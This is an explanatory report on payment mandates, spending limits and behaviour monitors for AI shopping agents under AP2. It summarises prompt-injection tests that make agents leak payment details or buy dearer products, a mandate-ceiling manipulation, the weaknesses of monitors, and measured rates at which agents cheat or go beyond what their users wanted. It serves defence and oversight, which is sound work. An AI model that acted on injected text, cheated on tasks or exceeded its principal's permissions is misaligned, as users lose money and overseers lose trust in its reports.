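where $\succeq$ means "at least as good, according to this family". The verifier can see $x$, but it usually can't see the other holidays in $A$. It would also need a formula for weighing a shorter transfer against a cheaper flight. Many people couldn't provide one, even though they would recognise a bad choice immediately.

AP2 requires fixed code for verification, although a language model could judge whether the holiday fits the family's description. The requirement makes sense because the model would have to read the merchant's descriptions, which could mislead it as easily as they mislead the shopping agent. Two verifiers using language models might also reach different conclusions about the same order.

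American Express has run into this difficulty with its planned protection against agent errors. Coverage may be unavailable when the customer's intent is "subjective or non-verifiable", ABC Money reports, and the examples given, "best" and "really nice", are common in shopping requests.

The most useful addition is therefore probably the conditions under which the agent must ask the family. The family can require the agent to ask before buying a nonrefundable ticket without explaining how it weighs refunds against price, and software can enforce that rule. The agent provider could keep the family's priorities and trade-offs in its own records, in the family's words. They wouldn't block a payment, but they would give someone resolving a dispute more information than a $5,000 limit does.

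The agent could still write the wrong weekend into a rich mandate, just as it could fill in the wrong printer model for Ana. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks the person wants, but if nobody notices the mistake, every verifier will enforce it.

### Tests of misled agents

A merchant can also influence the agent's decisions, because the agent reads the merchant's product descriptions. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) showed in small tests of an early version of AP2 that prompt injection could affect product rankings and expose customer data. Louck and colleagues later ran a larger set of tests on version 0.2. They put misleading text into product descriptions and gave the descriptions to AP2's sample shopping agent, which ran on the small Gemini models intended for it.

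In 90% of 50 trials, the text made the agent request another customer's payment details. In 56% of another 50 trials, it corrupted the signed basket, for example by changing a price or adding an item. A third test used false claims about products instead of instructions, and the agent chose a more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials. The last result is the most troubling for mandates, because the basket contained a genuine product at its advertised price and all the signatures and hashes were correct.

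The first two rates are high partly because the researchers improved their wording over three rounds. The first round succeeded in only 32% and 14% of trials. The rates therefore describe an attacker who has time to practise, as a dishonest seller would.

The results also depended on the model. False product claims worked in 23.3% to 73.3% of trials across 17 Google models, and larger models weren't reliably safer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the more expensive product in 41.1% of trials, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so in 1.2%, often because it checked the claim or suggested another product. Better training can help. But AP2 doesn't determine which model an agent provider uses, and Ana may not know how well her agent's model resists false claims.

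Google's own consumer assistant was vulnerable too. After it read a web page containing a false claim, it recommended the more expensive product in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording. It never did so without the claim. When the researchers pasted one of the claims directly into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials, so its protection seems to have covered what the user typed but not what it found online.

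The sample agent in the main tests was built for purchases with the person present, and its mandates contained no constraints. An empty list passes every check, so these tests didn't show how well a properly limited mandate would work. Louck and colleagues therefore applied two of AP2's constraints afterwards to misled purchases from 27 models:

| Effect of the misleading text | Cases | Result of AP2's checks |
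|---|---|---|
| Payment sent to the wrong payee | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| Price raised from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A limit at the requested price rejected all of them |
| Extra item added without changing the total | 597 | The amount limit accepted all of them |
| A dearer product promoted | 567 | A tight limit rejected all of them, but a generous one would not |

The constraints worked well when someone had set suitable values. AP2's line-items constraint, which wasn't part of this comparison, should also reject the extra items because it limits the basket to the approved quantities. But the code that performs these checks must also be sound. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 flaws in AP2's sample code and specification, including a failure to enforce payee restrictions. The researchers confirmed one flaw on a running server and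 found the rest by examining the code. A company's own system may not share these flaws, since they are in a reference version.

An attacker may also change the limits before anyone signs them. Aviv and colleagues built a test system because they found no complete public deployment of AP2. In one demonstration, a customer asks for a camera for at most $50. The merchant supplies misleading information about the payment terms, and an earlier change to the agent's instructions has weakened the step that should catch the discrepancy. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the payee. The approval screen presents the extra $30 as room for checkout costs, and the customer accepts it. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and the payment passes every check.

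This demonstration shows that the attack is possible but does not measure how often it would succeed. The researchers propose that fixed code compare the proposed ceiling with the customer's original limit and reject anything higher. The trusted surface should also display the exact maximum and warn the customer when any payee is allowed. The comparison works only if the $50 figure reaches the fixed code without passing through the language model, perhaps because the customer types it into a separate field.

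Misleading claims about products need a different defence, because they can influence an agent's choice even when its limit is correct. Louck and colleagues propose asking the person to confirm when the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. In one test, their rule flagged all 68 purchases in which the agent had been misled. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product without a budget, but none of the eight with one, because it treats a budget as permission to spend that much.

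That exception would matter to Ana. Suppose a $190 cartridge fits her printer, but a seller's false claim persuades her agent to buy one for $280. Because she has set a $300 limit, the rule wouldn't require her to confirm the purchase. Her mandate would limit the overpayment on this order to $110, but the same seller could mislead her agent again on the next order.

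## Spending limits and what they guarantee

The $300 cap in Ana's mandate applies to each order separately, so overpayments can add up. To limit them, someone has to keep a running total and refuse any order that would take it past $1,000.

### Five kinds of limit

| Kind | Ana's version | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Per purchase | No order over $300 | Any number of $300 orders |
| Cumulative | No more than $1,000 a month | A single $1,000 order |
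| Frequency | No more than three orders a week | Three orders of any size |
| Payee or category | Office suppliers only | Anything an office supplier sells, including gift cards |
| Time | Weekdays until 31 December | A bad order on a Tuesday |

A per-purchase limit is the easiest to enforce, because a verifier can check it from the order alone. It is also easy to get around, since an agent can split a $450 order into two of $225. Cumulative and frequency limits depend on earlier orders, so somebody has to keep a record of them.

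Limiting the number of steps an AI agent can take doesn't by itself limit how much it spends. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets for language models, which are billed by the amount of text processed. Some developers had relied on a maximum number of steps to control costs. In Khan's tests, which used a spending cap of about half a cent, agents with only a step limit spent up to 14 times the cap because each step could cost far more than expected.

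### Why an instruction to the agent isn't enough

If Ana only told her agent never to spend more than $1,000 a month, it might still overspend. The agent's language model would process that instruction alongside product pages and emails, and text an attacker planted in them might lead the model to treat the limit as no longer in force. Even without an attacker, the agent might miss a purchase or add up the total wrongly.

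A bank or wallet that enforces the limit runs fixed code that adds each new payment to the running total and compares the result with $1,000. The code doesn't read the product pages, so text injected there can't change the check. An attacker who has taken over the agent can send any request, but the code will refuse any payment over the remaining budget. AP2 relies on such enforced constraints to bound the financial damage from prompt injection.

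This works only if every payment goes through the party that keeps the count. If the office supplier has Ana's card on file, an agent logged in to her account can order without using the wallet. The agent must also be unable to raise the limit, so changing it should require Ana's face or fingerprint and not just her password.

### What one budget guarantees

Let $B$ be the budget and $T$ the total of the payments approved so far. The enforcer approves a new payment, $x$, only if

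$$T + x \le B$$

and then adds $x$ to $T$. The total can therefore never exceed the budget. Any money that Ana loses to theft, prompt injection or a mistake is part of that total, so she can't lose more than $1,000 in a month. If the agent has already bought $600 of paper that she wanted, an attacker can take at most $400.

Other limits can lower the bound. If Ana also allows no more than $N$ orders a month, each costing at most $c$, her greatest possible loss, $L$, satisfies

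$$L \le \min(B,\ N \times c)$$

With three orders of up to $300, that comes to $900.

A spending limit guarantees less when several providers each keep their own count. Suppose Ana uses agents from four providers and gives each provider the same $1,000 limit. If each provider counts only its own agent's purchases, the agents can spend $4,000 in total without breaking any provider's limit. Ana could instead set each limit at $250, which keeps the total at $1,000 without coordination, but then no agent could buy a $280 cartridge. A shared budget avoids both problems, but all four agents have to pay through the same enforcer.

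Renewing a mandate can also start a new count of what the agent has spent. If Ana's mandate expires every week and each replacement comes with a new $1,000 allowance, her agent can spend at least $4,000 a month. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ActWithin* that signing a credential again must not refill its allowance. Spending under the old and new credentials should be counted in the same record for as long as either can still be used to make payments.

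The date on which a budget resets matters too. With a calendar-month budget, a thief can spend $1,000 on 31 January and another $1,000 on 1 February. A rolling window prevents this by counting all payments from the previous 30 days:

$$x + \sum_{\text{previous 30 days}} x_i \le 1{,}000$$

With a 30-day window, the $1,000 spent on 31 January still counts on 1 February, so the enforcer refuses any further payment. The enforcer has to store the date of every payment, and Ana can't stock up at the end of one month and again at the start of the next. The window also doesn't quite match a monthly limit. A payment made on 1 January no longer counts on 31 January, so the agent could spend $2,000 in that calendar month. Ana could close this gap with a 31-day window.

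### Two orders at the same moment

Suppose Ana is furnishing the studio, so she removes the $300 limit but keeps the monthly budget. Her agent sends two $600 orders at once, one for a desk and one for shelves:

| Step | Desk order | Shelving order | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wallet reads a total of $0 | | $0 |
| 2 | | Wallet reads a total of $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $600 is under $1,000, so the order passes | | $0 |
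| 4 | | $600 is under $1,000, so the order passes | $0 |
| 5 | Wallet records $600 | | $600 |
| 6 | | Wallet records $600 | $600 |

Ana has now spent $1,200, but the record shows only $600 because the wallet added each order to the zero it had read earlier. The wallet would therefore allow another $400 in spending.

This is a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of two processes. A person shopping by hand would rarely trigger it, but an agent can send many orders at once and may repeat an order if it doesn't get a quick reply. An attacker could also trigger it on purpose. If 20 orders of $300 all reached the wallet before it updated the total, they would all pass and cost Ana $6,000.

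Khan reproduced the problem with several agents sharing a budget for model use. When the agents shared an unprotected counter, they overspent in all 30 trials, even though the arithmetic was correct. When the software made each agent wait its turn to check and update the counter, they never overspent. Khan designed the test to trigger the problem, so the results don't show how often it occurs in practice.

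### Reserving the money first

The remedy is to check the total and set the money aside in one indivisible step, called an atomic reservation. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a payment-control system from their company, ChainIT. The system makes this reservation before it issues a credential that permits one exact payment and works only once.

The enforcer now keeps two figures, the amount spent, $T$, and the amount reserved, $R$. It accepts a payment only if

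$$T + R + x \le B$$

If the desk order arrives first, the enforcer reserves $600 for it. The sum for the shelving order is then $0 + 600 + 600 = 1{,}200$, so the enforcer refuses that order. If the shelving order arrives first, the enforcer refuses the desk order instead. The paper reports no test of ChainIT's system, but the system depends on an indivisible update, which is a standard feature of databases.

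If the payment succeeds, the enforcer counts the reserved money as spent, and if it fails, the enforcer releases the money. A payment that gets no reply is harder to handle, because the supplier may have charged the card just before the connection dropped. Blackburn and colleagues would have the system find out whether the payment went through before trying again. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software for running AI agents that sets budgets for computing resources. When an outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, the software counts the whole reservation as used. Applied to payments, this rule would keep Ana's loss within $1,000, but she might be unable to use $600 that she never spent.

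Reservations also tie up money when the final price isn't known yet, as when an agent rents computing power. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost of each call to a language model. If Ana's agent reserved $250 for every $50 job, four simultaneous jobs would tie up her whole budget but cost only $200. Ordinary purchases mostly avoid this problem, because the merchant states the total at checkout.

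### Using each approval only once

A thief or a faulty program might also submit the same signed approval twice. *APEX* (2026) describes a payment system that keeps a record of used tokens and rejects any that reappear. If an agent repeats a payment request because it got no reply, the system recognises the request's reference and doesn't charge twice.

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar check for AP2. Each mandate contains a nonce, which the verifier looks up and records in one indivisible step, so two copies that arrive together can't both pass. The mandate also contains a hash of details such as the task, the agent and the merchant, so no one can use the mandate with a different merchant.

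The researchers, who work at eBay, tested their verifier in simulation. A basic verifier that checked only signatures and expiry dates accepted every repeated or redirected mandate, while theirs rejected them all. The nonce check alone missed redirected mandates, and the hash check alone missed exact repeats. Since the basic verifier could not detect either attack, the result mainly confirms that the new checks work as intended. They are also fast, as the whole verification took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 requests per second.

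The paper predates version 0.2 of AP2, which added its own defences against repeated use. The verifier rejects mandates after a short time, such as 60 seconds, so it suits a closed mandate for one order better than an open one that lasts a month. It also doesn't add up amounts, so four $280 mandates, each with its own nonce, would all pass and take Ana over her budget. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a manipulated agent from using a valid mandate for the wrong purpose.

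### Who keeps the count in AP2?

AP2 has a budget constraint that adds each new payment to the earlier payments under the same mandate and compares the sum with a maximum. The budget has no reset date. A separate recurrence constraint controls how often the agent may reuse the mandate, such as daily, weekly or monthly.

Neither constraint quite matches what Ana wants. "Monthly" allows one payment a month, but she wants several payments that total at most $1,000. The closest match is a mandate that lets the agent pay on demand, has a $1,000 budget and expires at the end of the month. She would have to sign a new one every month, so the agent could again spend two full budgets within two days.

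The recurrence constraint can also set a maximum number of payments. The verifier must check that the "current occurrences" do not exceed this maximum, but it is unclear whether that count includes the payment under review. If it does not, a maximum of 12 allows a thirteenth payment.

AP2 requires someone to track past payments but doesn't specify who. The credential provider (Ana's digital wallet) checks the payment mandate, and the card network may check it too. If Ana's mandate allows cards from two wallets, each wallet might have a record of only its own payments and approve $1,000, for a total of $2,000. She can avoid this by allowing only one card from one wallet. A limit on the payment token that the card network issues to her agent would also work, as long as the agent has no other token.

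The rule against using one mandate for several purchases is weaker still. To guard against a manipulated or malicious agent, AP2 forbids the agent from signing overlapping closed mandates unless it has receipts rejecting the earlier ones. The security notes address this rule to the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent, meaning its language model, so the component most exposed to manipulation is responsible for preventing the attack. Wallets, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to.

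So if Ana's mandate limits each payment to $300 but sets no total budget, a compromised agent could sign ten closed mandates for $300 each. Each would pass the amount check, and Ana would be relying on a wallet or network that had chosen to look for repeated use.

AP2's implementation notes suggest a stronger arrangement, in which ordinary code checks each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. A manipulated language model then can't approve the extra purchases on its own. But the agent provider or a contractor runs this code, and a merchant can't tell from a signature whether the check took place.

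The rule, read literally, also conflicts with recurring purchases. A successful order produces a success receipt rather than a rejection receipt, so the agent could never place a second order. Aviv and colleagues offer a more workable reading, in which an open mandate can support several purchases if its recurrence and budget constraints allow them and the running totals stay within the limits.

AP2's units are also inconsistent. It defines the amount range in whole cents but gives an example with a maximum of 100.50. The budget constraint has no stated unit, and its example, 1000.00, looks like dollars. Payments are in cents, so a $280 order appears as 28000. A wallet that compared this directly with a budget of 1000.00 would refuse Ana's first order. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the agent provider writes $1,000 as 100000 cents and the wallet reads the figure as dollars, Ana's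 agent could place 357 orders of $280 before the wallet refused one.

### When counting payments works better

For some tasks, a limit on the number of payments can reduce losses more than a limit on their total amount. Zheng and colleagues consider an agent that must make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves an alternative recipient for each one but allows at most one change. The payer then redirects the 12-unit payment, but all four payments fall due before the payment service can verify that decision. Meanwhile, an attacker has taken over the agent.

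The payment service could cap the total that goes to alternative recipients. This cap must be at least 12 units, or the genuine change would fail. The attacker can then send 12 units to the old recipient and 4 to each of the other three alternatives, so all 24 units are misdirected. If the service instead allows only one payment to an alternative recipient, the attacker can misdirect 12 units to the old recipient and 4 to one alternative, for a total of 16. No rule can do better without new information, because the attacker could carry out an approved but outdated plan.

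How much the count limit reduces the worst-case loss depends on the payments. On simulated transaction amounts, the reduction was 16% to 17% when a quarter of the payments in a batch of 16 to 64 could change. On a set of unmodified test scenarios, with one change allowed, it was 2.7%. If all payments are the same size, the two limits give the same result.

### What limits miss

Many harmful actions cost nothing. Ana's agent could email her client list to a stranger, delete her order history or accept a supplier's one-sided contract. A free trial can also turn into a paid subscription that the supplier bills by a route that bypasses the budget. Preventing such actions requires limits on what the agent may do, as well as what it may spend.

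Other purchases are harmful only in combination. A web address that resembles a bank's, a mailing list and a bulk-email account might each cost less than $50, but together they equip someone to run a phishing campaign. The enforcer would see less than $150 of ordinary business services, and no single merchant would see all three purchases.

Steady waste is a more likely problem for Ana. Each time her agent buys the $280 cartridge instead of the $190 one, she loses $90. Three such orders a month come to $840, which is well within her budget, and waste $270. Over a year she loses $3,240, though the agent never breaks either limit. Finding this loss is a task for behavioural monitoring, which has to compare the purchases with each other and with what she asked for.

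### How tight should the limits be?

A lower budget reduces the possible loss but blocks more orders that Ana wants. Suppose the studio needed less than $600 of supplies in eight months of the past year, between $600 and $900 in three months, and $1,150 in the remaining month:

| Monthly budget | Greatest monthly loss | Months with a blocked order |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | $600 | 4 |
| $900 | $900 | 1 |
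| $1,000 | $1,000 | 1 |
| $1,200 | $1,200 | 0 |

On these figures, $900 is a better choice than $1,000, because it interrupts her no more often and puts $100 less at risk. Raising the budget from $600 to $900 avoids three interruptions a year, while raising it again to $1,200 avoids only one more. Whether a larger budget is worth the added risk depends on what happens when the agent has to stop. A late toner order is a nuisance, but a missed tax payment could be expensive.

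Tight limits can also make the studio easier to disrupt. An attacker who takes over the agent can use up the budget early in the month, and the enforcer will then refuse Ana's genuine orders. Zheng and colleagues note the same weakness in limits on the number of payments.

Frequent approval requests can also weaken security, because people who receive too many start approving them by reflex. Blackburn and colleagues would let an agent act alone within its limits and have it ask a person about any order beyond them. Approval would cover only that order and leave the standing limit unchanged. AP2 is less convenient because an order that clearly exceeds the budget ends in an error, and the agent would then have to start again and ask Ana for a new mandate.

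Blackburn and colleagues also suggest requiring approval when the payee is new or the destination has changed, not only when the amount is large. Ana could give her agent a fairly generous budget for suppliers she already uses and approve the first order from anyone else herself. Even a $20 cartridge from an unfamiliar seller would then need her approval, but a supplier she had already approved could still overcharge her.

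## Detecting behaviour that departs from the mandate

A monitor has to read a log of the agent's actions over time to detect that Ana is losing $90 on each overpriced cartridge. The monitor may be a program, a second AI model or a person. It raises an alarm or blocks the next action when the agent seems to be departing from what its principal asked.

### Forbidden, unusual and unwanted actions

| Deviation | Example from Ana's agent | What can find it |
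|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: the action breaks the mandate | A $450 order under a $300 limit | Fixed rules |
| Unusual: the mandate allows the action, but the agent doesn't normally do it | Six small orders in one night from an agent that places three a month | Statistics |
| Unwanted: the action is allowed and usual, but Ana wouldn't want it | Overpriced toner from the same seller every time | A person or a second model that reads the task |

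Fixed rules can cover sequences as well as single actions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes tools that record an agent's earlier calls and check the order of events or where a value came from. Such a rule could stop an agent from adding a bulk-email account after it has bought a lookalike web address and a mailing list. But someone has to think of that combination in advance to write the rule. Surapani and colleagues count limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in agent security.

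Statistical monitoring can detect problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as orders a thief places with a stolen token. It also flags harmless changes, such as Ana's agent buying four chairs after she hires four people.

Actions that conflict with an agent's purpose are the hardest to find. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an action can show no sign of an attack and stay within the agent's permissions.

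Suppose Ana's agent has always bought the $280 cartridge from the same seller, although another shop sells a suitable one for $190. The orders follow the rules and match the agent's history. They would also pass a check that each action contributes to Ana's task, since she does need toner.

A person who read Ana's instruction and saw the $190 offer would ask why the agent hadn't taken it. One such order might have an innocent explanation, such as faster delivery, but twelve out of twelve would be harder to explain. The reviewer therefore needs the instruction, the offers the agent rejected and several months of orders. Statistics could have helped only if the agent had first bought from several sellers and later switched to one.

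### Building a baseline

A baseline describes an agent's normal behaviour. To build one, the operator of the monitor takes logs from a period it trusts, chooses something to measure, and calculates the average and the standard deviation, which shows how widely the values usually spread. If the agent's paper orders average $40 with a standard deviation of $10, an $80 order scores

$$z = \frac{80 - 40}{10} = 4$$

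The order is four standard deviations above the average. The monitor flags scores above a threshold. The operator can set this threshold so that a small share of trusted orders would exceed it.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used the same idea to look for failures in simulated airline and retail customer service. At each step, $t$, they recorded a list, $h_t$, of the $d$ numbers that represent the language model's internal state. They calculated the average, $\mu$, and standard deviation, $\sigma$, of each number from successful runs only. The score for a step is its typical distance from those averages:

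$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \left\lVert \frac{h_t - \mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert$$

The monitor scores each run by its most unusual step. The test used 660 runs, of which 64 had succeeded. Given one failed and one successful run at random, the monitor would score the failed run as more unusual about 79% of the time (an AUROC of 0.787), compared with 50% for guessing. Counting the steps in each run gave an AUROC of 0.716. A language model that read the transcripts scored 0.433, no better than guessing, because agents that gave up often ended as politely as agents that had succeeded.

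Only a company that runs the model can see its internal state, so Ana's bank couldn't use this monitor. A version that compared the text of each run with the text of successful runs scored only 0.551.

The quality of the baseline also depends on the runs used to build it. In these tests, a run succeeded if it left the airline's or shop's database in the right state. A supplier can deliver overpriced toner on time, so Ana's steered orders would look like successes and become part of the baseline.

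### Why agents are harder to profile than cardholders

Banks look for stolen cards by comparing each purchase with the cardholder's habits, such as where and when they shop. Websites can add clues from the customer's device, typing rhythm and mouse movements. An agent offers few of these clues. It may send its requests from a data centre at any hour, and a thief using the same agent product will produce similar requests.

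An agent's behaviour can also change suddenly when its provider updates the model. The agent may start choosing different shops or splitting orders differently, although Ana has changed nothing. Naagarajan and Streif tested a mild change by making an agent's word choice more random. With the old baseline, the monitor's score fell from 0.818 to 0.793. A new baseline raised it to 0.814. They warn that a baseline doesn't reliably carry over to a different agent, so a new model needs new trusted runs. If the updated agent favours one seller, those runs may lead the monitor to treat the favouritism as normal.

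A baseline can also become stale when the other party to a conversation changes. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced the model that played the customer, the score of their text-based monitor fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while the one based on internal states held up. If a shop installed a new sales agent, a monitor that reads Ana's logs could get worse in a similar way.

Departures from the mandate are also harder to detect when an agent is given a new task. With one sentence, Ana can set her supplies agent to organising a trade-fair stand, and its past orders won't show what normal behaviour looks like for that task.

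Thousands of agents may also run on the same model and behave alike. This helps at first, because an agent provider can build a baseline for a new customer from other customers' agents. But if the model favours one seller, comparing Ana's agent with the others will not reveal the bias, because they all share it. An update to the model can also change all the agents' behaviour at once and set off thousands of alarms.

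### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a payment company monitors 100,000 agent purchases a day, of which 0.1% deviate. Its monitor catches 90% of the deviating purchases and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| | Purchases | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deviating | 100 | 90 |
| Normal | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

Only about one alarm in 12 is true. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the company needs about 91 hours of review a day, or more than 11 full-time reviewers.

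If $\pi$ is the share of purchases that deviate, $d$ the share of those that the monitor catches and $f$ the share of normal purchases that it wrongly flags, then the share of alarms that are true, called precision, is

$$\frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

This monitor's precision is 8% when 0.1% of purchases deviate, 48% when 1% do and 83% when 5% do. A test with many attacks can therefore make a monitor look far more precise than it would be in ordinary use.

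Catching more deviations would barely raise the share of alarms that are true. Even if the monitor caught all 100, that share would be only 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%.

Naagarajan and Streif reach a similar conclusion about their own monitor, which they recommend using to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace the review. A version that combined several signals caught 63% of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate. At that rate, 25% of its alarms would be correct if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did.

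### Catching a slow change

Some deviations can be detected only over several days. Suppose a busy studio's agent normally averages two purchases a day and starts averaging four. A single day with four purchases is weak evidence of the change, because an agent still averaging two would make four or more on about one day in seven, assuming purchases are independent.

A cumulative-sum test adds up the evidence. Each day it scores how much better the day's count, $x$, fits an average of four than an average of two:

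$$\ln \frac{e^{-4}\,4^x / x!}{e^{-2}\,2^x / x!} = 0.693x - 2$$

The monitor adds this score to a running total, but never lets the total fall below zero, so a long quiet period can't hide a later change:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + 0.693x_t - 2)$$

It raises an alarm when the total reaches 5. Here is one possible week after the change:

| Day | Purchases | Day's score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
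| 1 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.47 | 2.32 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.77 | 3.09 |
| 5 | 2 | −0.61 | 2.48 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.16 | 4.64 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.77 | 5.41, alarm |

At two purchases a day, the average score is −0.61, so the total keeps returning to zero. At four a day, the average score is 0.77, and the total reaches 5 in between six and seven days on average.

A lower alarm level gives a faster warning but more false alarms. For this test, the average time between false alarms is at least $e^h$ days, where $h$ is the alarm level:

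| Alarm level | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 4 days | At least 20 days |
| 5 | 6 to 7 days | At least 148 days |
| 8 | About 10 days | At least 2,981 days |

A level of 5 seems comfortable for one studio, but a company monitoring 10,000 such agents might still get up to 67 false alarms a day. Real orders also tend to bunch, for example on Mondays, which would add more false alarms.

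The delay matters for spending limits. By the time the alarm sounds, the agent will have made about 26 purchases since the change, 13 more than usual. With a $300 limit on each purchase and no overall budget, the extra orders could cost $3,900. If all 26 were bad, the loss could reach $7,800. A budget of $1,000 a week would cap the loss far sooner. A principal should therefore base the budget on how much they could afford to lose before the alarm sounds, as well as how much they expect to spend.

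### How monitors perform in tests

Copty and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, compared four monitors on about 10,500 logged runs of simulated agents for banking, travel, office work and messaging. Nearly all the runs contained a prompt injection, and 2,480 of the attacks succeeded. A monitor had to find the successful attacks after the event and leave the other runs alone. All four used the same language model, GPT-4o. The false-alarm rates below follow from the paper's other figures:

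| What the monitor compared the log with | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.1% | About 11% |
| The agent's settings | 91.4% | About 13% |
| A structured profile of the agent's purpose | 93.3% | About 9% |
| The user's request (an existing monitor called AlignmentCheck) | 91.2% | About 1% |

In the test, 95.9% of AlignmentCheck's alarms were correct, but almost a quarter of the runs contained a successful attack. If only one in every 1,000 purchases deviated from the mandate, about 7% of its alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because most of the harmless runs in the test contained a failed attack, which leaves suspicious text in the log. Only 97 runs contained no attack, too few to give a reliable false-alarm rate for ordinary purchases.

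Copty and colleagues prefer the profile, which had the higher AUROC (0.949 against 0.909) and might therefore do better with a different threshold. The profile sets out what the organisation and the developer want the agent to do, and the user's request is checked against it. This suits a company worried about staff misusing its agents. Ana needs a monitor that starts from her own request, as AlignmentCheck does. None of the runs tested a choice as subtle as that of her overpriced toner.

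Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they happen. The monitor is a second model that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might sway it towards approval, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain planted text. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking, and then reasons at length only about the actions this first step would block.

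On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second step cut this to 0.4%. The full monitor missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. If the same rates applied to the 100,000 purchases, the monitor would raise 83 true alarms and about 400 false ones.

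In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A monitor of Ana's agent would have the same difficulty determining whether "buy toner" covers the most expensive toner on the page.

People may do worse than automatic monitors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have taken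 less care in a test environment than they would with their own projects. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Still, Forestell's thousand approvals would lead one to expect the decline.

Anthropic's usage data suggests that people oversee agents better by reviewing plans than by approving single actions. Users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes but 3% of requests to approve a single action. Likewise, a monthly summary that compares what Ana paid with cheaper offers might help her notice more than another approval screen would.

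An outside test of the same monitor produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study that used deliberately ambiguous instructions for tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. Of 253 actions, the system let through 81% of those it should have stopped and blocked 19.8% of those it should have allowed. Many actions never reached the second model because other rules had already let them through. Among the 160 that did, the system still let through 70.3% of those it should have stopped. An AI model labelled the actions with some human checking, so the labels may contain errors. But such a wide gap between the two tests suggests that the monitor's performance depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what is allowed.

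*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether a monitor changes its verdict when the action stays the same but the permission changes. Qwen3.5-9B judged both cases correctly in 4 of 24 pairs, the larger Qwen3.5-27B in 23, and a model called Safeguard in 20. A monitor that fails this test may have learned which actions sound dangerous without checking what the principal allowed.

Monitors trained on examples of attacks also raise false alarms. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites one that was trained on 35,000 artificial logs and wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless logs. The monitor in *DriftNet* (2026) raised only 14 false alarms in its test, but in 12 of them it gave a probability above 99% that the run was an attack, so raising the threshold would do little to remove them. Several of the false alarms involved ordinary browsing on unfamiliar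 websites, which a shopping agent does routinely.

OpenAI has monitored its own coding agents at a much larger scale. According to IT Brief Australia, its monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months. It raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs, few enough for people to review. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but this comparison leaves out any cases that both missed.

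Most monitoring programmes have trouble measuring what they miss. Evaluators at NIST used an AI tool to search agents' logs for cheating and had people confirm every case it found, but they acknowledge that it may have missed others. To measure how much a tool misses, researchers need logs in which they already know what happened. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, built such a collection by hand and included harmless runs for comparison. *TrajAD* (2026) creates faulty runs by altering good ones. Neither collection focuses on purchases.

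### How often agents deviate

The share of actions that deviate, $\pi$, depends on the model. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often agents cheat by passing a check without doing the task properly. A shopping agent might do this by inventing two price quotes after its principal asked it to compare three. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates over 25 scenarios:

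| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These scenarios give the agent an opportunity to cheat, so the rates don't apply to every action. But Gray Swan argues, in a report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that agents meet such opportunities many times a day. With ten opportunities a day, a model that cheats 0.8% of the time would cheat about twice a month, and one that cheats 4.1% of the time would cheat about 12 times.

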